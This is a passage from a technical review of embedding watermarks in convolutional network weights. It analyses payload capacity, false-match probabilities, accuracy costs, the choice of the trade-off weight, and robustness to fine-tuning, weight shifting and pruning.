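| 2,304 | 4,096 | 1.78 | above 0.9999 | 0 | not reported |

Every row agrees with the formula, but the payload doubled from one run to the next, so there were no runs between 1.78 and 3.56 bits per entry. A true limit anywhere in that range would fit the table equally well.

Statistics provides better evidence for the exact position of the transition. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, has the same loss as the perceptron, so the analogy carries over, with the key's rows as data points and w as the coefficients. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) simulated 4,000 data points with normally distributed entries, 50 times for each setting. When the outcomes were evenly split and there were more than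 two data points per coefficient, no choice of coefficients got every sign right in any run. Candès and Sur also prove that the transition's width in M/T shrinks as one over the square root of the number of data points.

*Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) notes that the loss has a minimum at finite coefficients only if no set of coefficients gets all the signs right. Below the limit, some w gets every bit right, so the embedding loss keeps falling as w grows in that direction, and only the task loss and weight decay stop the growth. Above the limit, the embedding loss has a minimum at a finite w, where some bits are wrong.

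The fraction of wrong bits can be estimated by replacing the cross-entropy with a squared error against targets of plus and minus one, which has an exact solution. The expected bit error rate is then Φ(−√(M/(T − M))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. At 3.56 bits per entry this gives 27% (calculated here), close to the measured 28.3% and 26.2%. At 7.11 bits per entry it gives 34% against a measured 29.1%, so it is only a rough guide. The reported loss of 0.535 for 2,048 bits in the smallest layer is also consistent with a failed embedding, since a host vector of zeros, which carries no message, would have a loss of 0.69 per bit.

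Cover's formula applies to decoders that read a sign, so it does not apply to Li and colleagues' periodic extractor. In their tests, the extractor read 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 bits without error from the three layers, or 2.08 bits per entry in each. Under the sign rule, random payloads of these sizes would fit with probabilities of about 8%, 2.5% and 0.3% (calculated here), so three successes in a row would be very surprising. At 2,048 bits in the smallest layer, the periodic extractor misread 5% of the bits and the sign rule misread 28.3%. Nagai and colleagues also suggest replacing the single-layer decoder with a multi-layer one to get past the limit.

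The limit depends on M, the number of averaged weights, and not on the size of the layer. The smallest host layer has 36,864 weights but only 576 averaged weights, so the sign rule allows about 1,152 bits. Applying the key to the raw weights would raise this to about 73,700 bits, but the key would be 64 times as large and anyone could scramble the mark by reordering the filters.

### Why the margins shrink

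Uchida and colleagues' rule is partly right, since a payload close to the limit fits with little margin. Cover's formula can be used to tell whether a solution exists, but not how far the projections are from zero. According to *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024), the physicist Elizabeth Gardner first worked out the case with a margin, about two decades after Cover's result. She measured the volume of the set of weight vectors of a given length that satisfy all the conditions.

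Suppose that every bit must have a margin of at least κ|w|, where |w| is the length of the host vector. Lengthening w increases all the margins in proportion, so κ measures how comfortably the message fits. For large M, the highest load that still allows this is

$$\frac{T}{M}=\left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(t+\kappa)^2\,dt\right]^{-1}$$

as *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) gives it. With κ = 0 the integral is one half and the load is 2, which is Cover's limit.

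Solving for κ at the payloads tested in the smallest layer gives 1.14 for 256 bits, 0.56 for 512 and 0.075 for 1,024 (calculated here). Going from 256 to 1,024 bits reduces the best guaranteed margin about fifteenfold for a host vector of the same norm. Training can compensate by increasing the norm of w, but weight decay and the task loss work against this.

In the smallest layer, the measured loss rose only from 0.0005 to 0.0008 between 256 and 512 bits, then jumped to 0.067 at 1,024. The middle layer's loss jumped similarly at the same load, from 0.0015 at 1,024 bits to 0.037 at 2,048. If all bits had equal margins, the smallest layer's losses would correspond to a margin of about 7.6 at 256 bits and 2.7 at 1,024 (calculated here).

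Load doesn't fully explain the differences in loss. The largest layer had a loss of 0.011 with only 256 bits, far higher than the smaller layers had at heavier loads. One possible reason is that it has 256 filters, so averaging divides the embedding gradient by 256 instead of 64, and the same trade-off weight has less effect.

### How likely a chance match is

Even an unmarked network yields a string of bits, so the owner needs to know how closely that string must match the watermark to make chance an implausible explanation.

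Take any fixed host vector other than zero and draw a random key without looking at it. Each projection is a sum of normal draws multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation |w|. It is positive or negative with equal probability, and different rows are independent. Every bit therefore matches the payload with probability one half, and the number of matches K follows the binomial distribution:

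$$\Pr(K\ge k)=2^{-T}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\binom{T}{i}$$

This requires no assumption about the weights, however structured they are, because all the randomness comes from the key. It doesn't matter whether the key or the weights came first, as long as the key is independent of the weights. The rule therefore also covers an honest owner who tests a key drawn years ago on someone else's network.

By chance, 128 of 256 bits should match on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The unmarked network of 2017, with a BER of 0.531, had 120 matches, one standard deviation below the mean. In a similar check on marked networks, *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* reports that ten random counterfeit payloads matched an average of 48.56% of the bits in one network and 49.41% in another. The standard deviation for an average over 2,560 bits is about one percentage point (calculated here), so both figures look like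 chance.

That paper accepts an ownership claim at a detection rate of at least 88.28% for 256 bits and gives the probability of a chance match as less than 2⁻¹²⁸. That bound is slightly too low, because 88.28% means 226 matching bits, for which the paper's formula gives about 2⁻¹²⁶. The probability falls below 2⁻¹²⁸ at 227 bits, or 88.67% (calculated here). The error has no practical consequence, since both probabilities are about one in 10³⁸.

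Under this strict standard, the owner can lose 29 of the 256 bits and still pass. A 64-bit payload could never meet the standard, because even a perfect match would occur by chance with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. At 1,024 bits the required detection rate falls to about 70% (calculated here), though in a small layer those bits would have much smaller margins.

Trying many keys weakens the evidence, because the chance that at least one of n keys passes is at most n times the chance for a single key. Someone who tested a billion random keys per second for a year would try about 2⁵⁵ keys, and the probability of reaching 226 matches would still be only about 2⁻⁷¹. With a laxer threshold of 176 matching bits, or 69%, about one key in a billion passes by luck, so a billion tries would be more likely than not to produce a match (both calculated here).

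An owner can also test for a match many times without realising it. Testing the keys of 1,024 customers multiplies the chance of a false match by 2¹⁰, which is harmless at the strict threshold. Undoing a shuffle of the preceding layer's filters carries a much greater risk of a false match. The 64 input grids of the smallest host layer have 64! possible orders, or about 2²⁹⁶. If the owner could choose the order that made the message appear, about 2⁴⁰ of them would give a perfect 256-bit match in an unmarked network (calculated here). So the owner has to recover the order without using the key, for instance by comparing the suspect's filters with the original's.

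The rule does not cover a key that someone fits to the weights after seeing them, because that key is not independent of w.

### How much change a bit can take

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for damage. Suppose someone changes the host vector by Δw without regard to the key. Each projection then moves by the sum of the products $X_{ji}\,\Delta w_i$, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |Δw|, the length of the change. A bit with margin m flips if its projection moves by more than m in the wrong direction:

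$$\Pr(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{|\Delta w|}\right)$$

The bit error rate to expect is the average of this over all the bits.

| Margin divided by \|Δw\| | Chance that a bit flips | Expected flips among 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 41 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.01 |

Uchida and colleagues reported an embedding loss of 1.066 for an unmarked network, which is what one would expect if the host vector had a length of about 2. With the equal margins estimated earlier, a change as large as this ordinary host vector would flip about 0.007% of the bits of a 256-bit payload and about 9% of the bits of a 1,024-bit payload in the same layer (calculated here).

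The rule is an approximation because real changes are seldom independent of the key. Training built the marked w from the key's rows, so any change that depends on w, such as pruning its smallest entries, also depends on the key. Halving every weight is an extreme case. The change is half as long as w, so the rule predicts a 2.3% chance of flipping a bit with a margin of |w|, but no projection changes sign. It helps to split Δw into a part along w, which only rescales the projections, and a part at right angles to w, which acts as noise. The rule should work best for changes unrelated to the first mark, such as a second payload written with an unrelated key.

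Together with Gardner's formula, the rule shows that a useful payload is much smaller than the largest one that fits. Suppose the owner of the 576-entry layer wants fewer than 1% of the bits to flip when the host vector changes by half its own length. Every bit then needs a margin of about 1.16|w|. Even with the best possible w, the layer can hold only about 250 bits at that margin (calculated here), compared with 1,152 with no margin. *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks* (2024) similarly objects to treating message length as capacity, because message length does not account for the damage to the model's performance or what an adversary may do to the weights afterwards.

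## What the watermark costs in accuracy and how the trade-off weight is set

The capacity formulas don't include the classifier, so only training runs can show how the watermark affects accuracy. The basic test is to train the same network with and without the embedding loss and compare the errors on images not used in either run.

### The 2017 runs

Uchida and colleagues used a small version of a wide residual network, with three groups of layers from which the three host layers come. In a residual network, shortcuts add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, and "wide" means that the layers have more filters than usual. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, started at 0.1 and fell to a fifth of its current value after 60, 120 and 160 passes. They embedded a 256-bit watermark in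 the smallest host layer, with λ = 0.01.

| Key | Test error | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 8.04% | |
| Random | 7.97% | 0.0005 |
| Direct | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| Difference | 8.37% | 0.062 |

Uchida and colleagues conclude that the random key doesn't harm the classifier and that the other two keys harm it slightly. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the data don't support the second. If a network's true error rate is 8%, its measured error on a random test set of 10,000 images has a standard deviation of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000), or 0.27 percentage points. Two networks tested on the same images share some of their mistakes, which reduces the noise in the gap between them. If they share half, the standard deviation of the gap is still about 0.28 points (calculated here). The largest gap in the table, between the random and the difference key, is 0.40 points, or about 1.4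 standard deviations, so these runs can't rank the three keys by accuracy.

The figures are also the lowest test errors each run reached. Choosing the best point in training by using the test images makes every figure slightly too low, including the unmarked run's.

The other two embedding situations gave similar results:

| Situation | Second training without the mark | Second training with the mark |
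|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 | 7.66% | 7.70% |
| Fine-tuning, Caltech-101 to CIFAR-10 | 7.93% | 7.94% |
| Distilling, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 | 7.86% | 7.75% |

Training the unmarked network a second time lowered its error from 8.04% to 7.66%. Without that control, the marked network's 7.70% would look like a benefit of the watermark. The experiment shows that an owner can add a mark to a finished network without losing accuracy. But the second training was as long as the first and started again at a learning rate of 0.1, so the experiment does not show that marking takes little enough compute to repeat for every customer.

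Uchida and colleagues also varied the payload and the layer:

| Host layer | 256 bits | 512 bits | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (M = 576) | 7.97% | 8.47% | 8.43% | 8.17% |
| Middle (M = 1,152) | 7.98% | 8.22% | 8.12% | 8.93% |
| Largest (M = 2,304) | 7.92% | 7.84% | 7.84% | 7.75% |

The twelve test errors average 8.14%, against 8.04% for the single unmarked run. The worst, 8.93%, is above the unmarked run by about three times the sampling error, and Uchida and colleagues attribute it to a payload larger than M. But the same payload exceeds M by far more in the smallest layer, and the test error there was only 8.17%, even though over a quarter of the bits came out wrong. In the largest layer, all four marked networks had lower errors than the unmarked one, and the error fell as the payload grew. The 8.93% could be a real effect of the watermark or just chance,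 and a few repeat runs would have settled it. Nagai and colleagues report 8.05% in another table for what looks like the same set-up as the 7.97% network, a small sign of how much the error varies for reasons unrelated to the payload.

### Repeated runs and other networks

Training varies from run to run because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. *RIGA* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2021) measured this variation by training over 1,000 models with different random seeds. RIGA uses a trained extractor and an extra loss term to hide the mark. The brackets give the 95% bounds on accuracy.

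| Task | Unmarked accuracy | Accuracy with 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.92% (97.21–98.32) | 97.80% (96.97–98.57) |
| Gender from face photographs | 95.05% (94.74–95.96) | 96.15% (95.02–96.72) |
| Sentiment of food reviews | 83.89% (82.72–84.55) | 83.33% (82.40–84.32) |

The bounds are between 1.1 and 2 points apart. If the 2017 network varied as much, two runs without a watermark could easily differ by half a point.

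The loss of 0.56 points on the food reviews and the gain of 1.10 points on the faces are probably both real. Wang and Kerschbaum conclude that the scheme preserves accuracy, and the ranges do overlap, but they describe single models, and averages over many models are much more precise. Even with only 100 models behind each average, the standard error of the gap on the food reviews would be about 0.07 points (calculated here). Wang and Kerschbaum attribute the gain on the faces to the extra loss terms, which act as regularisers. However, they trained the unmarked models without any regulariser, and an ordinary one might have helped those models just as much.

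*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* has the broadest comparison for the original method. It trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual one, on five image collections, with λ = 1 and a starting learning rate of 0.01.

| Images | AlexNet, unmarked | AlexNet, marked | ResNet-18, unmarked | ResNet-18, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.05% | 91.01% | 94.76% | 94.87% |
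| CIFAR-100 | 68.24% | 68.43% | 76.23% | 76.22% |
| Caltech-101 | 68.07% | 68.54% | 68.83% | 68.99% |
| Caltech-256 | 44.27% | 44.73% | 54.09% | 53.47% |
| TinyImageNet | 42.42% | 42.50% | 53.48% | 53.36% |

The marked network was more accurate in six of the ten pairs and less accurate in four. On average it gained 0.07 points, with a standard error of 0.10 (calculated for this report, treating the pairs as independent), so an average loss of more than about 0.15 points is unlikely in these settings. The largest single loss, 0.62 points, is within the range of ordinary variation. In the same paper's tests of its own scheme with different payloads and layers, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy ranged from 75.84% to 76.73% with no trend. The unmarked network's accuracy was 76.23%, near the middle of that range.

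In *WaterMAS*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2024) found much larger effects. They compared their scheme with four earlier ones, including the 2017 method, on five networks. Four classified CIFAR-10 images. The fifth, DeepLab-v3, labels every pixel of a street scene, and its error is one minus the average overlap between the predicted and true regions.

| Network | Unmarked error | Error with the 2017 method |
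|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 9.56% | 9.68% |
| MobileNet | 27.11% | 27.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.69% | 13.50% |
| SwinT | 16.28% | 21.76% |
| DeepLab-v3 | 29.52% | 36.23% |

The losses of 5.5 points on SwinT and 6.7 on DeepLab-v3 are far too large to be sampling error. On SwinT, which is a transformer rather than a convolutional network, the three other schemes that could be tested also raised the error, to between 18.47% and 21.15%. The unmarked SwinT run may have had an unusually low error by chance, or this set-up may be sensitive to any disturbance. On DeepLab-v3, the other three schemes stayed within 0.7 points of the unmarked network, so the loss there seems to come from the 2017 method.

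These are single runs, and De Sousa Trias and colleagues were not aiming for the best accuracy. Their unmarked ResNet-18 has three times the CIFAR-10 error of the one in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*. They also used the earlier methods' reference settings instead of tuning them to each network. The results suggest that a λ that was harmless on a small CIFAR-10 network can reduce accuracy on a different one, but they don't show that the method always lowers accuracy by several points on networks like those tested.

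### Embedding after training

When Uchida and colleagues wrote the message into a finished network without using any images, they minimised

$$\tfrac12\,|w-w_0|^2+\lambda E_R(w)$$

where $w_0$ is the trained host vector and λ sets how much movement the message is worth.

| Strength λ | Distance moved, \|w − w₀\| | Bit error rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 8.04% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.324 | 8.52% |
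| 10 | 1.82 | 0 | 10.57% |
| 100 | 4.00 | 0 | 13.00% |

The distances are calculated from the squared distances in the paper. Sampling error matters less than in the comparisons above, because the networks differ in only one layer and were tested on the same 10,000 images. At strength 10, the modified network made 253 more mistakes than the original.

The tested strengths are far apart, so a strength between 1 and 10 may embed the whole message and lower accuracy by less than the 2.5 points lost at strength 10. But a strength of 1 already lowers accuracy by half a point without embedding the whole message.

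Training the network and the mark together avoids this loss of accuracy, although it doesn't move the host vector any less. The 256-bit network with the random key has an average margin of about 7.6, which by Gardner's formula requires a host vector at least about 6.7 long (calculated here), against roughly 2 in an unmarked network. So joint training moved the host vector further than any run in the table, and the test error was 7.97%.

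The mark adds a pattern to the host layer's output grids, and later layers trained without that pattern will respond to it in unhelpful ways. If the classification loss is active during embedding, those layers can learn to cancel the pattern, for example by giving the grids weights that add up to about zero. The host layer's own filters can adjust too, since the message fixes only their average.

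The watermark doesn't have to be embedded from the first step of training. Fine-tune-to-embed also starts from a finished network, and its test error was 7.70%, against 7.66% for its control. The important condition is that the classification loss and the training images are used during embedding. Nagai and colleagues compare embedding after training to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task loses its ability at the first. They suggest borrowing methods developed to prevent it, which might help an owner who no longer has the training images.

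### How λ acts during training

In joint training, λ controls how hard each step pushes the bits. The size of the push follows from the gradient. At the start, the average of 64 random filters is close to zero, so every projection is close to zero and every confidence is about 0.5. Write η for the learning rate. If the loss is a sum over the bits, one step moves a projection along its own row of the key by

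$$\Delta z\approx \eta\cdot\frac{\lambda}{L}\cdot M\cdot 0.5=0.1\times\frac{0.01}{64}\times 576\times 0.5=0.0045$$

The overlaps with the other 255 rows add or subtract about 0.003 for a typical bit.

The optimiser also uses momentum: each step keeps 90% of the previous one and adds the new gradient. A steady push therefore builds up to ten times its original size, here 0.045 per step. If nothing opposes it, a bit reaches a margin of 2 after roughly 100 steps, and one pass through the training data takes 781 steps. If the loss averages over the bits instead of summing over them, progress is 256 times slower, and the same margin takes about 30 passes.

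The push weakens as the bit becomes safer, because it is proportional to one minus the confidence. Adding up the steps for a single bit that starts at zero gives its margin z at the end of training:

$$z+e^{z}-1=G,\qquad G=10\cdot\frac{\lambda}{L}\cdot r\cdot\sum_{\text{steps}}\eta$$

Here r is the squared length of the bit's row in the key, which is 1 for a direct key, 2 for a difference key and about 576 for a random key. The 10 comes from momentum. The learning rates of the 2017 schedule add up to about 5,775 over all steps.

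This formula ignores the classification loss and the interference between bits, so it may be only a rough approximation. To test it, the table compares the final embedding losses that Uchida and colleagues report for all three keys with the formula's predictions, calculated here under different assumptions about the training code.

| Key | Reported loss | Predicted: sum over bits, no weight decay | Predicted: average over bits, no weight decay | Predicted: sum over bits, with weight decay |
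|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Difference | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Only the predictions for the direct key are close. They give an average of 2.07 for the weights that carry a bit, and Uchida and colleagues observed a peak near 2 among that layer's weights. The prediction for the random key is too low by a factor of about two and a half, which is unsurprising because the bits interfere with one another only when that key is used.

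It is nearly certain that training summed the loss over the bits, as in the printed formula, and that the paper's tables give averages. Weight decay also seems not to have acted on the host layer. This fits the code, where the watermark uses the host layer's regulariser setting. According to Keras' *Layer weight regularizers*, weight decay uses the same setting, so the watermark replaces it unless the watermark's regulariser also includes decay.

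Without weight decay, the watermark term keeps increasing the margins, so doubling λ has the same effect on the bits as doubling all the learning rates or training twice as long. With weight decay, the margin settles where the watermark term and the decay balance, and longer training doesn't raise it. For the random key with the 2017 settings, this happens at a margin of about 3.3 (calculated here).

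The margin also grows slowly with λ. Once the margin is large, it is roughly the natural logarithm of G, so a tenfold increase in λ adds only about 2.3 to it. The owner therefore gains little from a very large λ, while the gradient that the watermark loss applies to the filters early in training grows in proportion to λ.

The step size doesn't depend on which of the three host layers carries the mark. The largest layer has four times as many filters as the smallest, which makes the embedding gradient on each weight four times smaller, but the squared length of its key's rows is four times larger. These effects cancel because M/L is 9 in every layer. The number of filters therefore can't explain why the largest layer ended with a much higher embedding loss than the others. The classification loss may act more strongly on that layer, the nearest to the output.

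### Why λ values from different papers don't compare

The strength in the after-training experiment is a different quantity from λ in joint training, even though both multiply the embedding loss. After training, the opposing term is a squared distance, and the solution satisfies

$$w-w_0=\frac{\lambda}{T}\,X^{\top}(b-y)$$

if the loss is an average over the T bits. The strength directly sets how far w moves. In joint training, the opposing term is the classification loss, and λ sets a speed.

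The after-training distances also show that the loss in that experiment was averaged over the bits. With an average, the equation predicts movements of about 0.7, 2.4 and 4.3 for strengths 1, 10 and 100, close to the reported 0.61, 1.82 and 4.00. With a sum, the predictions would be between 175 and 1,100 (calculated here). The strength of 10 in that experiment and the 0.01 in joint training therefore multiply different losses.

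Differences of this kind also appear between papers:

- Summing or averaging over the payload changes the push by a factor of T, which is 256 for the usual payload.
- The squared length of the key's rows matters in the same proportion. MPAI, a standards organisation that describes the 2017 procedure, allows keys drawn from a normal distribution, from −1 and 1, or from 0 and 1. The first two have the same average squared length, but a key of zeros and ones has half of it. Its rows also overlap heavily, so the push depends on the payload. With a payload of all ones, every row pushes the host vector in nearly the same direction.
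- Averaging over L filters divides the gradient by L. A scheme that applies its key to raw weights doesn't have this factor, and one that averages differently has another.
- The learning rate and the number of steps multiply λ, as the formula for G shows.
- The optimiser matters as well. The formula holds for gradient descent with momentum. Adam, another common optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so λ only matters in relation to the classification gradient. Li and colleagues report that Adam also visibly changes the distribution of the marked weights.

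Comparing λ values alone can be misleading. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* uses a λ of 1, a hundred times the 0.01 used in 2017, but its learning rate is ten times smaller. If its code sums the loss over the 256 bits, the watermark term moves the weights about ten times as far per step as in 2017, other things being equal. If the code averages the loss, the term moves them about 1/25 as far (both ratios are calculated here). Wang and Kerschbaum also use 0.01, but with a trained extractor and Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, so their λ isn't directly comparable with the 2017 value either.

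### Published tests of different λ values

Very few papers vary λ. The 2017 and 2018 papers report joint training only at λ = 0.01, and their one sweep is in the after-training experiment, which measures something else. De Sousa Trias and colleagues ran a grid search over the settings of their own scheme, but only on ResNet-18. The widest sweep in joint training is in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, where an attacker uses λ between 1 and 1,000 to add a second mark to a network. Accuracy on the new task stayed relatively stable across that range.

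That last result suggests that a wide range of λ values is harmless, which is plausible given how slowly the margins grow. But it comes only from ResNet-18 on two small image collections, and the DeepLab-v3 result suggests the opposite. Nobody seems to have tested the original method in print at several values of λ, with repeated runs, on networks where it is known to reduce accuracy, which would settle the matter.

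### Choosing λ

An owner therefore has to choose λ for each network. The procedure below uses the estimates above to narrow the range, then training runs to pick a value.

1. Decide on a margin. By the rule for random changes, a margin of four times the length of the expected change in w leaves almost no wrong bits. If the mark should survive a change as long as an ordinary host vector of 2, the margin should be about 8.
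2. Check whether the code sums or averages the loss, whether weight decay acts on the host layer, and how long the key's rows are. For gradient descent without decay on that layer, solve the formula for λ. With the 2017 settings, a margin of 8 requires a λ of about 0.006 (calculated here), so 0.01 was a sensible choice. If the code averages, multiply the result by T.
3. Train several unmarked networks with different seeds to find out how much the accuracy varies by itself. Give them the same regularisation as the marked ones, apart from the watermark.
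4. Train marked networks at the estimated λ and at values ten times smaller and ten times larger. Smaller steps are a waste of computation, because the margin depends on the logarithm of λ. After each run, record the smallest margin as well as the bit error rate, since a rate of zero can hide bits that are barely correct.
5. Compare accuracy on images set aside for this purpose, and keep the test set for the final choice. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, it takes about 16 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.3 points, and about six runs for a loss of 0.5 (calculated here).
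6. Take the smallest λ that reaches the margin with an acceptable loss of accuracy. If none does, reduce the payload or move the mark to another layer before trying a larger λ.

The fifth step takes a lot of compute for a large network, and the watermark can make each run slower. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* reports 24.3 seconds per pass through the data with the 2017 method and 23.6 without, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. De Sousa Trias and colleagues measured 49 seconds with the watermark and 12 without for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the overhead seems to depend mostly on the implementation. An owner who can do only one or two runs can still check the margins, which vary far less than accuracy does, but cannot rule out a loss of a few tenths of a point.

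## Whether the message survives changes to the model

An owner can rarely assume that a copy of the network is unchanged when reading the watermark. Someone with a copy may fine-tune it, prune it, train a new network on its outputs or rearrange its parts, sometimes without knowing it is watermarked. The tests in this section embed a message, change the network and then read the bits again.

### What a fair test requires

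Whether the message survives depends on how survival is defined. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes, including the 2017 method, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They count a mark as removed only if its match with the original falls below a threshold and the changed network loses at most five percentage points of accuracy. Without the accuracy condition, every scheme would fail, since anyone can erase a mark by making the network useless.

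To set the threshold, they read 100 random keys of 100 bits each from 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks and 20 unmarked ImageNet networks, and took the match rate that chance exceeds 5% of the time. For the 2017 method this was 57.98% on CIFAR-10 and 58.17% on ImageNet. Coin tosses would give 58.2% (calculated here), which supports the claim that an unmarked network matches each bit half the time. But one unmarked network in twenty would pass this test, whereas the 88.28% threshold for 256 bits practically excludes a chance match. A mark with 70% of its bits correct would pass the first threshold and fail the second, so the match rates are more informative than the verdicts.

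They also recommend testing on a small image collection, one with large images and one with many classes, because robustness on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to ImageNet, or vice versa. Testers should report how much data the attacker had and how long the attack took compared with training from scratch. They should let both the defender and the attacker choose among several settings, so that a scheme doesn't fail because of a poor choice of λ. They should also measure accuracy for each class, because a network that misclassifies every image in one ImageNet class loses only about 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy.

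None of the eleven schemes survived every attack. Among the attacks that modify the marked network directly, including several kinds of fine-tuning, pruning and rounding the weights, only one removed the 2017 mark. Lukas and colleagues designed that attack specifically for marks held in averaged weights.

### Fine-tuning

Nagai and colleagues embedded 256 bits in the smallest host layer and then trained the network again without the embedding loss. They recovered all 256 bits correctly in both tests, but the embedding loss rose.

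| First training → second training | Embedding loss before | Embedding loss after | Bit error rate | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0 | 7.69% |
| Caltech-101 → CIFAR-10 | 0.0060 | 0.0156 | 0 | 7.88% |

If all bits had equal margins, the margin would have fallen from 7.6 to 7.1 in the first test and from 5.1 to 4.2 in the second (calculated here). The mark was weaker in the Caltech-101 network even before fine-tuning. Nagai and colleagues attribute the higher loss to the difficulty of that dataset, whose images they had shrunk from roughly 300 by 200 pixels to 32 by 32.

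*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* re-tested the original method in 2025 on two larger networks, transferring them between pairs of image datasets in both directions. The paper replaced the classifier with a randomly initialised one, then trained either all the weights or only the host layer and the classifier for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. Before this retraining, the detection rate was 100% for every network.

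| Move | Network | Detection rate, all weights trained | Accuracy | Detection rate, host layer and classifier only | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 92.18% | 65.03% | 74.21% | 58.75% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 97.26% | 72.49% | 70.31% | 49.97% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 100% | 89.00% | 91.01% | 85.48% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100% | 93.29% | 85.93% | 89.35% |
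| Caltech-101 → Caltech-256 | AlexNet | 98.43% | 43.21% | 96.09% | 40.71% |
| Caltech-101 → Caltech-256 | ResNet-18 | 99.60% | 45.69% | 93.36% | 39.04% |
| Caltech-256 → Caltech-101 | AlexNet | 100% | 72.90% | 100% | 71.56% |
| Caltech-256 → Caltech-101 | ResNet-18 | 100% | 78.48% | 100% | 74.03% |

When all weights were trained on the new task, the mark lost bits only if that task had more classes than the old one, presumably because more classes require the layers to change more. Both tests by Nagai and colleagues ended on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so neither involved an increase in the number of classes. This probably explains part of the difference between the two sets of results. The margins may also have differed, because the two papers used different networks, learning rates and values of λ.

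Weight decay is unlikely to be the cause, because on its own it shrinks all the projections by the same factor and doesn't change their signs. At the 2025 settings, weight decay alone would shrink them by about a third over the whole fine-tuning run (calculated here).

Training only the host layer and the classifier damaged the watermark much more than training all the weights, because the host layer had to do all the adapting that the frozen layers could not. By the margin rule for random changes, the ResNet-18 host vector moved about half a margin when all the weights were trained, and nearly two margins when only the host layer and classifier were (calculated here, for CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100).

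This attack lowers the network's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, AlexNet ended 6.3 points lower than with full fine-tuning, and ResNet-18 ended 22.5 points lower. Unmarked networks lost 6.5 and 22.4 points under the same treatment, so the loss comes from freezing the other layers, not from the watermark. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* concludes that the attack fails because the resulting network performs poorly.

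That conclusion is too strong for the move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. There the restriction lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 3.9 points, and the detection rate fell to 85.93%, just below the 88.28% threshold. A thief might accept that loss of accuracy, since it is within the five points Lukas and colleagues allow. The owner would still have 220 matching bits out of 256, which happens by chance about once in 10³³ tries (calculated here). Even the worst result in the table, 180 matching bits, would occur by chance about once in 30 billion tries. That is still strong evidence if the owner drew the key before seeing the suspect network and tested only a few networks, though it falls well below the strict threshold.

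Nagai and colleagues advise putting the watermark near the input, where fine-tuning usually changes weights least and where a new task is less likely to require different layers. Their fine-tuning tests used only the host layer nearest the input, so they don't measure how much this placement helps.

### Removing the average

The mark affects all of a layer's filters equally, so it is held entirely in their mean. The attack that removed the 2017 mark, which Lukas and colleagues call weight shifting, exploits this. It subtracts a multiple s of the mean filter from every filter, adds a little random noise, and fine-tunes the network to win back the lost accuracy. Ignoring the noise, the host vector becomes

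$$w' = (1-s)\,w$$

At s = 1, only noise is left of the host vector. A value above 1 reverses the sign of every projection, but the owner could notice this, because a 0% match is as unlikely by chance as a 100% match. A thief therefore does best with a match near 50%.

The shift itself lowers accuracy, probably because the later layers have learned to compensate for the pattern the mark adds to the output grids. Fine-tuning lets them adjust again, and the attacker in these tests had at most a third of the training data. Weight shifting removed the 2017 mark on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also removed DeepMarks' marks, which use the same averaged filters.

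This attack requires no knowledge of the key, and anyone who reads the 2017 paper could think of it. That is a good reason to discount the zero error rates in the early fine-tuning tests, where nobody was trying to remove the watermark.

### Pruning

Nagai and colleagues removed a growing share of the 36,864 weights in the host layer, smallest first. All 256 bits were correct with 65% of the weights removed, and two were wrong with 80% removed. For comparison, they cite a well-known compression method that removed between 16% and 65% of the weights in AlexNet's convolutional layers and between 42% and 78% in those of VGGNet, another image network.

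A projection is a sum of products of weights and key entries, so a weight close to zero adds almost nothing to it. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 65% closest to zero account for only 17% of the sum of squares, and the closest 80% account for 35%. If the mark also shifts each weight by much less than the weights' own spread, pruning these weights would shrink the average margin by the same fractions, from 7.6 to about 6.3 and 4.9. Removing the same shares at random would shrink it by 65% and 80%, to about 2.7 and 1.5 (all calculated here). This agrees with the measured losses, which rose faster when the weights were removed at random.

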